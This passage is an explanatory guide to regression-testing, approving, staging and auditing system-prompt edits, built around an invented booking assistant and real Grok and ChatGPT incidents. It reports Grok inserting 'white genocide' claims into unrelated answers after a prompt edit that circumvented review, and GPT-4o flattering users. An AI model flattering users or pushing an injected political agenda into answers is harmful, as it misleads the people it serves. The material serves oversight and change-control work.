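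The staff could test the edit more cheaply by running only the nine requests that produced false promises, 30 times each under both prompts. If the old prompt produces false promises in 40% of these runs and the new one in 2%, the edit works on those nine requests, but the staff still won't know how often customers will receive a false promise.

Long lists of requirements cause the opposite problem, false alarms. If Fernway tests 40 requirements at the 5% level and the edit changed none of them, it should expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%. Testing each requirement at 5%/40 = 0.125% keeps that chance below 5%, but needs slightly more than twice as many cases for the same power. Alternatively, the staff can retest only the flagged requirements on fresh cases. Retesting at the 5% level would cut the expected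 number of false alarms from 2 to 0.1, while a real regression would usually show up again if the retest is large enough.

### Removing the new lines

If the new prompt does better overall, ablation can show which part of it helped. Suppose Fernway's staff remove the explanation at the end of line 4 and rerun the cases. If refund answers stay just as accurate and the assistant again shows the cancellation terms as often as it did before the edit, the staff should leave the explanation out.

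If a small test finds no effect from a clause, the clause may still have one that is too small for the test to detect. With 60 cases, the missed effect could be several points. A shortened line is a new edit, so the staff have to compare it with the old prompt again, preferably on cases they haven't used.

### Deciding by a rule

*From Prompting to Engineering* (De Martino, Broccia and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where six participants discussed how to manage prompts. It lists as an open problem how to define a regression when a model's output varies even if the prompt hasn't changed. Each team therefore has to choose its own definition, and should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who has spent a week on an edit will be tempted to excuse a bad result.

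A common mistake is to accept an edit because the test found "no significant difference". A small test rarely finds one, even when the edit did real harm. Bhardwaj uses three verdicts instead of two: pass, fail and inconclusive. Fernway could apply them as follows, using the 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the measured change:

- Pass if the whole interval lies above −3 points, the largest loss Fernway will tolerate.
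- Fail if the whole interval lies below zero and the group hasn't passed.
- Inconclusive otherwise, in which case the staff test that group again on a stated number of new cases and judge it by those alone.

The edit also has to improve answers about non-refundable tickets, with the whole interval above zero. Any booking made without the customer's agreement blocks the release, whatever the averages are. Zhou similarly recommends tying each threshold to an action, such as blocking the release or asking for further review.

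Suppose Fernway runs 300 cases three times under each prompt and gets these invented results:

| Group | Cases | Old prompt | New prompt | Change (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund questions, non-refundable tickets | 80 | 71% | 89% | +18 (+10 to +26) | Pass |
| Refund questions, refundable tickets | 60 | 95% | 96% | +1 (−2 to +4) | Pass |
| Bookings that should show the cancellation terms | 60 | 93% | 89% | −4 (−9 to +1) | Inconclusive |
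| Everything else | 100 | 94% | 94% | 0 (−2 to +2) | Pass |

Under the rule, Fernway has to run more booking cases before deciding whether to release the edit, even though the average over all 300 cases rose by about 4 points. With 240 new cases, the interval would narrow to about 2.4 points either side of the measured change, enough to detect a real loss of 4 points most of the time.

### Keeping the tests running

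A deployer can lose its tests when a supplier closes the service that hosts them. Customers of OpenAI's Evals platform stored their test cases there and ran them from a dashboard. On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that existing tests would become read-only on October 31 and that it planned to shut the platform down on November 30. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026), published on December 1, still described the closure as scheduled, so it does not confirm that the platform closed on November 30.

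Gonzales warns that a release process can report success even though a test never ran, which is harder to notice than a failed test. The release software should therefore count the results and stop the release if any are missing. For example, 300 cases run three times under each of two prompts must produce 1,800 results, with errors and timeouts counted separately from passes.

OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, an open-source tool. According to OpenAI's migration guide, Promptfoo tests sit in a configuration file that a team can keep with its code and run automatically. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring the company behind Promptfoo, which has promised to maintain the open-source version and keep supporting other providers' models. Whatever tool they use, deployers should keep their test cases and human labels in their own plain files, because these take the most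 work to replace.

### What a small team can afford

Few teams seem to run tests like this, judging by the lack of usable test cases in the projects that Tafreshipour and colleagues examined, and many will object to the cost. The 7,605 trials in Bhardwaj's experiments cost $227, or about 3 cents each. A booking assistant that runs one search and writes a short answer probably costs closer to that than to the $5 to $15 a run that Bhardwaj estimates for a complex agent. At 3 cents a reply, running 780 cases once under both prompts costs about $47. For the complex agent, Bhardwaj estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

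The larger expense is labor. At five minutes per case, writing 780 cases takes 65 hours. Labelling replies to check the validator takes more.

Teams with expensive agents can save money by stopping a test early. Bhardwaj used a sequential test, which updates a running total after every result, and reports 78% fewer trials. For example, a team might accept a pass rate of 95% but not 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss. Each failure then adds $\ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10$ to the total, and each pass subtracts 0.11. The prompt fails when the total reaches 2.89 and passes when it falls to −2.25, so the test can end after three failures or 21 passes in a row from the start. This version compares one prompt with a fixed standard, not with the old prompt. Repeatedly checking an ordinary test and stopping once the result is significant isn't a substitute, because five evenly spaced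 checks raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

A team that already has a large suite can rerun the most informative part of it first. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups similar cases, runs between one and four from each group under the new version, and uses the results and the agent's logs to predict which groups got worse. The paper tests this method on a coding agent, using 500 programming problems and two real edits by the agent's developers. One edit, mainly to the instructions for submitting finished work, cut the share of problems solved from 56.4% to 50.6%. The other replaced a strict text format for commands with tool calls and raised the share from 37.8% to 62.4%.

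Even after that large improvement, 12 of the 60 groups did worse. Some of these declines may be due to chance, since the groups had only 5 to 17 cases and any rise in failures counted as a decline. On these two edits, CASPER's ranking scored 27% to 49% better than a random order at putting the worsened groups near the top. Muse and colleagues tested it only on coding, and it needs complete logs of what the agent did, so it's of little use to a team that is just starting.

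Such a team could begin with 60 cases:

- 20 on the edited line, half of them safe look-alikes
- 10 past failures
- 10 conflicts
- 20 ordinary conversations that exercise the other lines

Three runs under each prompt produce 360 replies, which cost about $11 at 3 cents each. One person can read 360 short replies in an afternoon without knowing which prompt produced each one, so the team doesn't need a model to check them. The team should still write its decision rule first.

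This version would catch an edit that does serious damage, such as one that makes the assistant deny refunds to customers who are owed them. Under the same assumptions about randomness, it could reliably detect a fall of about 7 points overall, or about 12 points within a group of 20 cases. It would detect a 3-point fall less than one time in four. If 60 cases showed no failures, the true failure rate could still be nearly 5% of requests. The test would also miss any regression in an unlisted requirement, and most regressions that appear only late in a long conversation.

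## Approving, releasing and documenting the edit

Fernway's new line 4 did well on refund questions, and one more round of booking cases will show whether it's ready for customers. Before releasing it, the company has to decide who may change the live prompt. If any engineer can edit the file that holds the prompt, any of them can change what every customer reads at any time, and mistakes will reach the public as quickly as fixes.

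### Two edits that nobody approved

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone edited the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on X. xAI said the edit directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, one user had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another had asked for a baseball player's salary history. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes a similar reply to a picture of a dog. When users complained, Grok apologized but immediately returned to the subject of South Africa.

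A line in the system prompt can affect replies on any subject. Wired's reporters, quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, noticed that many of Grok's replies seemed to start on topic before veering off. A validator that checked only whether each reply answered the question might have passed them.

On May 15, Grok also cast doubt on the accepted figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, possibly as a side effect of the edit. A purported copy of the edit included an instruction to be skeptical of mainstream narratives, and The Decoder suggests that Grok applied this to the Holocaust too. But Grok itself produced the copy and could have invented it, and xAI hadn't confirmed a link between the edit and the Holocaust comments when the article appeared.

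xAI took more than a day to explain. It called the edit an "unauthorized modification" and acknowledged that its code review process "was circumvented", but it didn't name the person responsible or describe how they had done it. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a monitoring team on duty around the clock.

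In a similar episode in February 2025, an edit had briefly stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI reversed the edit and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and, it said, hadn't absorbed xAI's culture. In a since-deleted post that Willison reproduces, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

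In February, the employee hadn't asked for approval. By May there was a review process, and someone bypassed it. A written rule that edits need approval would have been enough only for the first case. To prevent the second, the software that sends the prompt to the model has to reject any text without a recorded approval, much as Fernway's booking system rejects a booking unless the confirmation button has been clicked.

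xAI kept its promise to publish, at least for a while. In mid-July 2025 it announced changes that were meant to stop Grok 4 from searching for Musk's opinions before it answered. Willison could link that announcement to a dated edit on GitHub, which told Grok to base its responses on independent analysis. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) gives xAI's explanation, which was that the model inferred it should share its maker's views when someone asked what it thought. Together these gave outsiders a complaint, a cause and the exact line meant to fix it, which is more than most deployers record for themselves.

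Updates then became rare. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page showed that the repository had last changed on September 2. Another update followed around November. On May 31, 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a third-party listing, gave the last change as six months earlier, although its summary still described the repository as "actively updated". xAI may have left these prompts unchanged for half a year, but the public copy more likely fell out of date, since xAI had changed Grok's published prompts at least three times in about ten days in July 2025.

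### Who may change the prompt

At Fernway, anyone should be able to propose an edit, but no one should be able to approve their own, including the engineers who maintain the release software. A good approver for line 4 would be someone from customer service who knows the refund policy and will have to deal with the complaints. They also need enough standing to refuse a senior colleague. Because xAI didn't name the person behind the May edit, outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer would have dared to refuse it.

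The same rule has to cover everything else that reaches the model, including tool descriptions and the code that inserts documents. Zhou warns that changes to prompt templates and retrieval can alter a product's behavior with no visible change in the application's code. In July 2025, for example, code upstream of the Grok bot passed it deprecated instructions.

Some edits can't wait for a full review. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's prompt late on a Sunday in April 2025 because the model's flattery of users was already doing harm. Fernway could let the manager on duty approve an emergency edit after a short test, as long as the edit has an expiry date and someone else reviews it the next working day. Emergency edits tend to stay in the prompt. Platformer cites the writer Drew Breunig, who read a 17,000-word Claude prompt and found many "hotfixes" for problems discovered after release. One told Claude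 to recognize Trump as president, because the model's knowledge ended in October 2024. An expiry date would make someone check whether the product still needs such a line.

### Releasing it in stages

After approval, Fernway could release the new prompt in five steps:

1. A second person reads the old and new text side by side, then reads the complete text that the model will receive, along with the test results.
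2. The software gives the new prompt to 5% of customers. It assigns customers, not messages, so that nobody switches prompts halfway through a conversation.
3. The release pauses at each stage for a period fixed in advance, even if the first hours look good.
4. Staff watch a few signals for both groups: failed automatic checks, transfers to an agent, abandoned bookings, complaints, and any mismatch between the approved text and the text the model received. Someone also reads a sample of replies each day.
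5. If a signal crosses a limit written down beforehand, the software returns everyone to the previous prompt.

A 5% rollout can catch severe failures quickly, but it often misses small drops in quality. Suppose Fernway has 2,000 conversations a day, so 100 of them use the new prompt. If one reply in five went off topic, as might happen after an edit like Grok's, the chance of seeing at least one such reply in the first 20 conversations would be $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or about 99%. Those 20 conversations would take about five hours to accumulate.

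Suppose the edit causes the assistant to show the cancellation terms in 89% of bookings instead of 93%. If one conversation in five involves a booking, and the test uses the same 5% significance level and 80% power as the regression test, Fernway would need about 25 days to detect the drop at a 5% rollout and about four days at 50%. A sensible plan is therefore to run the edit at 5% for a few days to catch severe failures, then at 50% for at least four days to look for smaller losses like this one.

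Some harms take longer than that to appear. A customer who gets a false refund promise finds out only when the money doesn't arrive, perhaps two weeks later, so complaints can't be the main signal for this edit. Someone who checks 50 refund replies a day against the fare rules will find the problem sooner.

The rollback trigger should be a number, so staff don't argue about it while customers are getting bad answers. Suppose testing suggests the new prompt will transfer about 6% of conversations to an agent. If Fernway rolls back whenever 14 or more of a day's 100 conversations end in a transfer, chance alone will set off the trigger on fewer than one day in 250. A fault that raised the true rate to 20% would set it off on about 95% of days. A single booking made without the customer's agreement should trigger an immediate rollback.

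One person should be able to roll back the prompt without waiting for approval, since the earlier version was already approved. But replies written under the bad prompt stay in the history of open conversations, so the software may have to restart those conversations, and someone has to contact customers who received a false promise.

Known incidents suggest which steps matter most. The judgments in this table are based on published accounts because nobody has rerun those incidents with better controls.

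| Incident | Most likely to have caught it | Likely to have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | A second reviewer, who would have seen a line shielding two named people | Automatic monitoring, because few users ask that question and the replies look normal |
| Grok, May 2025 | Software that refuses unapproved text, or else a check for off-topic replies during a limited rollout | A second reviewer, because the editor bypassed review |
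| Grok, July 2025 | A comparison of the live text with the approved text | Review of the prompt file, because the old lines came from other code |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 (a model update) | A waiting period in which people read long conversations | User ratings, because people may like flattery |
| Claude Code's length limits, April 2026 | A large rollout that compares results on hard tasks | A second reviewer, because the line looked harmless |

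No single step catches all five. Most steps also work only if the editor goes through the release process, so the software that enforces the process is the first thing to build. Relying on the later steps is risky. Eight weeks after xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring, the restored instructions stayed live for 16 hours.

### What an auditor needs to know

Suppose a customer complains next year that on November 12, 2026, the assistant promised a refund. An auditor would need to know the exact prompt text the model received, which model it was, when that combination was live, who approved it, the reason for the change, and what the tests had shown. Because of the limited rollout, two prompts were live that day, so the date alone doesn't identify which one the model received. The log therefore has to record the prompt version for every reply.

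Here is a change record for line 4, with invented details. The final round of booking cases has passed.

```
CHANGE RECORD 41: Fernway booking assistant

REASON
  Nine false refund promises per 1,000 conversations remained
  after the search repair.

CHANGE
  Line 4 replaced. Lines 1, 2, 3 and 5 unchanged.

FULL ASSEMBLED PROMPT, FIXED PART
  1. You are the booking assistant for Fernway Travel. Help
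     customers find, book and change flights and hotel stays.
  2. Take prices and availability only from search_trips. Never
     estimate a price.
  3. Before calling book_trip, show the total price and the
     cancellation terms, and wait for the customer to agree.
  4. Answer refund questions from the fare rules supplied with
     the request. If they allow a refund for this ticket, give
     the amount and explain how to claim it. If they don't, say
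     so plainly and offer any change or credit they do allow.
     If the rules are missing or cover a different fare class,
     say that you can't confirm a refund, then transfer the
     customer to an agent. Customers cancel trips because of
     this answer, and we often can't restore a canceled booking.
  5. Keep replies under 120 words unless the customer asks for
     more.
  Tools:
     search_trips: finds trips and current prices. Needs places
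       and dates.
     book_trip: books one trip. Needs a trip number and a code
       from the confirmation button.
     cancel_trip: cancels one booking. Needs a booking number
       and a code from the confirmation button.
     transfer_to_agent: passes the conversation to a person.

ADDED TO EACH REQUEST
  Date, fare rules (log keeps the document version),
  conversation history, customer's message.
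  Text added by the provider: unknown.

HASH OF FIXED PART   7c1e...b94a (shortened)
MODEL SNAPSHOT       examplemodel-2026-08-20, temperature 0.3

REQUIREMENTS AFFECTED
  Refund answers match the fare rules. Missing rules lead to a
  transfer. At risk: cancellation terms, 120-word limit.

TESTS (old prompt, new prompt, change with 95% interval)
  Non-refundable tickets   71%  89%  +18 (+10 to +26)   pass
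  Refundable tickets       95%  96%   +1 (-2 to +4)     pass
  Cancellation terms       93%  89%   -4 (-9 to +1)     unclear
    240 new cases          92%  92%    0 (-2.4 to +2.4) pass
  Everything else          94%  94%    0 (-2 to +2)     pass

The edited prompt has two known failures. In five of 270 runs on past failures, the model still promised a refund, and some replies leave out a credit that the rules allow. The tests did not cover conversations of more than eight exchanges.

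AUTHOR        T. Lindqvist, product
APPROVER      R. Amaro, customer service, November 6, 2026
RELEASE       5% November 9, 50% November 12, all November 19
ROLL BACK TO  Version 40, hash e07d...51c3, same snapshot
REVIEW BY     February 19, 2027, or at the next model change
```

The staff should keep the inconclusive booking result in the record. If customers later complain about missing cancellation terms, someone who saw only the passing result would not know that the first test had pointed to a loss. The list of known failures also protects the approver, who can use it to show that they deliberately accepted a prompt with which the model still made a few false promises.

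Fernway's rollback version, version 40, was tested on a particular model snapshot. Once the provider retires that snapshot, restoring the old prompt won't restore the old behavior. The staff should then test version 40 on the new snapshot, or accept that they have no tested version to go back to.

### Keeping the text in version control

Version control software saves every version of a file and records who saved it, when and why. Git, the most common kind, can show the exact difference between any two versions and restore an old one. A deployer who stores prompts with a provider could manage without it.

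OpenAI offered such a store. According to OpenAI's *Migrate from prompt objects*, a request could contain a prompt's identifier and version number instead of its text, plus details such as the customer's name. OpenAI scheduled the service to close on November 30, 2026, along with Agent Builder, its visual tool for building agents. OpenAI tells users of the service to move the prompt text into their own code and track versions with saved changes, colleagues' reviews and tests.

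If an old log contains only an identifier and "version 1", nobody can now look up the prompt's wording unless the deployer exported it before the closure. A change record should therefore contain the prompt itself, not just a reference to someone else's copy.

The move takes away a convenience of stored prompts, which let a deployer correct a line, or undo the correction, without releasing the application again. OpenAI's *Prompting* suggests feature flags, which are switches that change a running program's behavior without a new release, as one of the tools for releasing and rolling back prompt changes. They restore most of that convenience, but a switch that anyone can flip also lets people bypass review. Fernway should let its switches choose only between versions that someone has already approved.

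A cryptographic hash lets an auditor check that a text is the approved one. A hash function turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that matches a given fingerprint.

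Fernway's software can compute the hash of the fixed part just before it sends each request, stop if the hash isn't on the approved list, and save the hash with the reply. The hash has to leave out the date, the fare rules and the conversation, because these change constantly and would give every request a different hash. For those parts, the log needs to include the document versions and, for as long as privacy rules allow, the messages. Zhou's list of privacy risks includes logs that keep sensitive prompts or outputs past their authorized period. The fixed text contains no customer data, so Fernway can keep it indefinitely.

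A hash doesn't prove when someone wrote a text, because a dishonest employee could alter an old record and compute a new hash for it. Git makes this harder by including the previous version's hash in the next one. In simplified form, if $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of text,

$$h_k = H(\text{record}_k \,\|\, h_{k-1})$$

Changing record 12 then changes the hash of every later record. Someone with full control of the repository could still rebuild the whole series and invent the dates, since Git accepts any date it is given. Willison openly turned Anthropic's published prompts into a Git history with fake dates to make the changes easier to browse. To prove that a record existed in November, Fernway could send the latest hash to its auditor every month. The auditor doesn't need to see the prompt until there is a dispute.

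### What three companies publish

A deployer can also publish its prompts, so that outsiders don't have to ask for the record. Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI each publish some of their prompts, but not all.

| Company | What it has published | History | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompts for its Claude chat products | An archive that goes back to July 2024 | Claude Code is closed source |
| xAI | Prompts for the Grok chat assistant and the bot on X | Dated edits, but none in the six months to May 31, 2026 | Text from other code, as in July 2025 |
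| xAI | The code and prompts of Grok Build, its coding tool | None, because xAI released everything at once in July 2026 | Earlier versions |
| OpenAI | Codex's base instructions and some of the text it adds while running | Public code | ChatGPT's own prompt |

In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. That is harsh on xAI, which has a repository of its own prompts, but it would be fair if nobody was maintaining the repository. Anthropic also records edits to the prompts of models already in use. On November 19, 2025, for example, it told Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that they needn't apologize to abusive users, a line that is also in Opus 4.5's prompt.

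Codex's files include the line that tells GPT-5.5 not to talk about goblins, so anyone who noticed the model's habit of mentioning them could find the fix. Willison (2026) notes in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that the prompt for Grok Build's subagents, which take on parts of a task, forbids them from revealing that prompt to the user, even though xAI has published it online.

### What a published prompt can't show

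A published file may be only part of what the model reads. Codex has a feature that keeps the model working toward a goal, mainly by inserting more instructions at the end of each turn. OpenAI publishes those instructions, but a reader who opened only the main prompt would miss them. Other added text isn't public. For example, OpenAI apparently gave GPT-5 the date and a default level of detail ahead of its customers' own prompts.

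Different users may also get different system prompts. ChatGPT's personalities had their own instructions, and any company that releases edits gradually has at least two versions live during each rollout. If Fernway had published version 41 on November 9, 95% of its customers would have been getting a different prompt from the published one.

Readers also cannot confirm that the published version is the one in use. xAI updated its repository by hand, and the lines it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts had never appeared there. Willison argued that the repository should update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. That would keep xAI from forgetting to update it, but a company that wanted to mislead people could still send the model a different prompt. An auditor with access to the servers can check the published text against the hashes in the logs. People outside the company can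 only try to extract the prompt from the product, and they cannot be sure the result is accurate.

Even a complete and accurate prompt may not explain a change in behavior. After xAI removed the February edit, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer than before, and in April tests it no longer repeated its earlier criticism. xAI maintained that the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects other controls, such as additional training, though an ordinary model update or different search results could also explain the change. Babuschkin replied that it was a good point when someone asked xAI to be open about such controls too.

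### What the law asks for

In the United States, the rules that come closest to covering system prompts apply to federal purchasing. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The February edit to Grok looks like the kind of hidden instruction that principle would forbid.

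The order directed the Office of Management and Budget to let vendors show compliance by disclosing the "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation", and to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. It doesn't make vendors publish their prompts. The office issued its guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on December 11, 2025, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. A company that sells an assistant to an agency should expect questions about its prompt, and could answer most of them from a change record.

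The EU's AI Act applies much more widely, but its terms differ from the usual industry ones and are easy to misread. Under the Act, a company that builds an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is a "provider", even if it rents the underlying model. Fernway would be the provider of its booking assistant, and probably its "deployer" as well, because it also uses the assistant.

A booking assistant isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring. Fernway's main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. A prompt edit can breach it, for example by telling the assistant to pose as a human travel agent.

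For high-risk systems the Act asks for much of what is in Fernway's record:

- Technical documentation, which the provider must keep up to date and retain for ten years, has to describe relevant changes over the system's life. It also has to include test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.
- The system must record events automatically, and both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
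- A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements.

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention prompts, so the effect of an edit matters more than its length. Rewording a refund rule is unlikely to qualify, but adding "Also rank applicants for our tour guide jobs" could turn Fernway's booking assistant into a high-risk hiring system. Planned changes fall outside the definition, so a provider of a high-risk system has a reason to describe in its first assessment the prompt edits it expects to make and how it will test them.

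The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Other rules may apply sooner. Zhou notes that in fields such as clinical research, a significant shift in behavior may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator, whatever caused the shift.

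### Whether to publish the prompt

None of these laws would require Fernway to publish its prompt, so the company has to decide for itself whether to do so. The best argument for publishing is that outsiders can spot problems. In January 2026, during a scandal over sexualized images Grok had produced, *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* quoted xAI's published safety rules. The rules prohibited sexual content involving children, but they also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. Critics could then challenge that specific line. But the file was two months old by then, so they couldn't be sure Grok was still using it.

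Publication can also help people with bad intentions. In the same example, someone who reads that the model will assume good intent knows to hide any bad intent. Publication also makes a product easier to copy and ends trade secret protection, which generally lasts only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep the information secret.

Competitors and attackers can usually extract the prompt anyway, which weakens both objections. The objections are stronger for fraud filters and other checks that run outside the model, since nobody can extract those by chatting with it. A deployer can publish its prompt and keep those checks private.

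Publishing the system prompt matters most for a general chatbot that millions of people ask about politics, because one line can bias many answers without any single user noticing. Fernway's customers gain less from reading five lines about flights. They would probably prefer a clear refund policy on the website and an auditor who can see everything when they complain. If Fernway publishes its prompt, its release software should post each version with the date and the share of customers who get it. An out-of-date copy could be worse than none, because a customer might rely on a refund rule that the assistant no longer follows.
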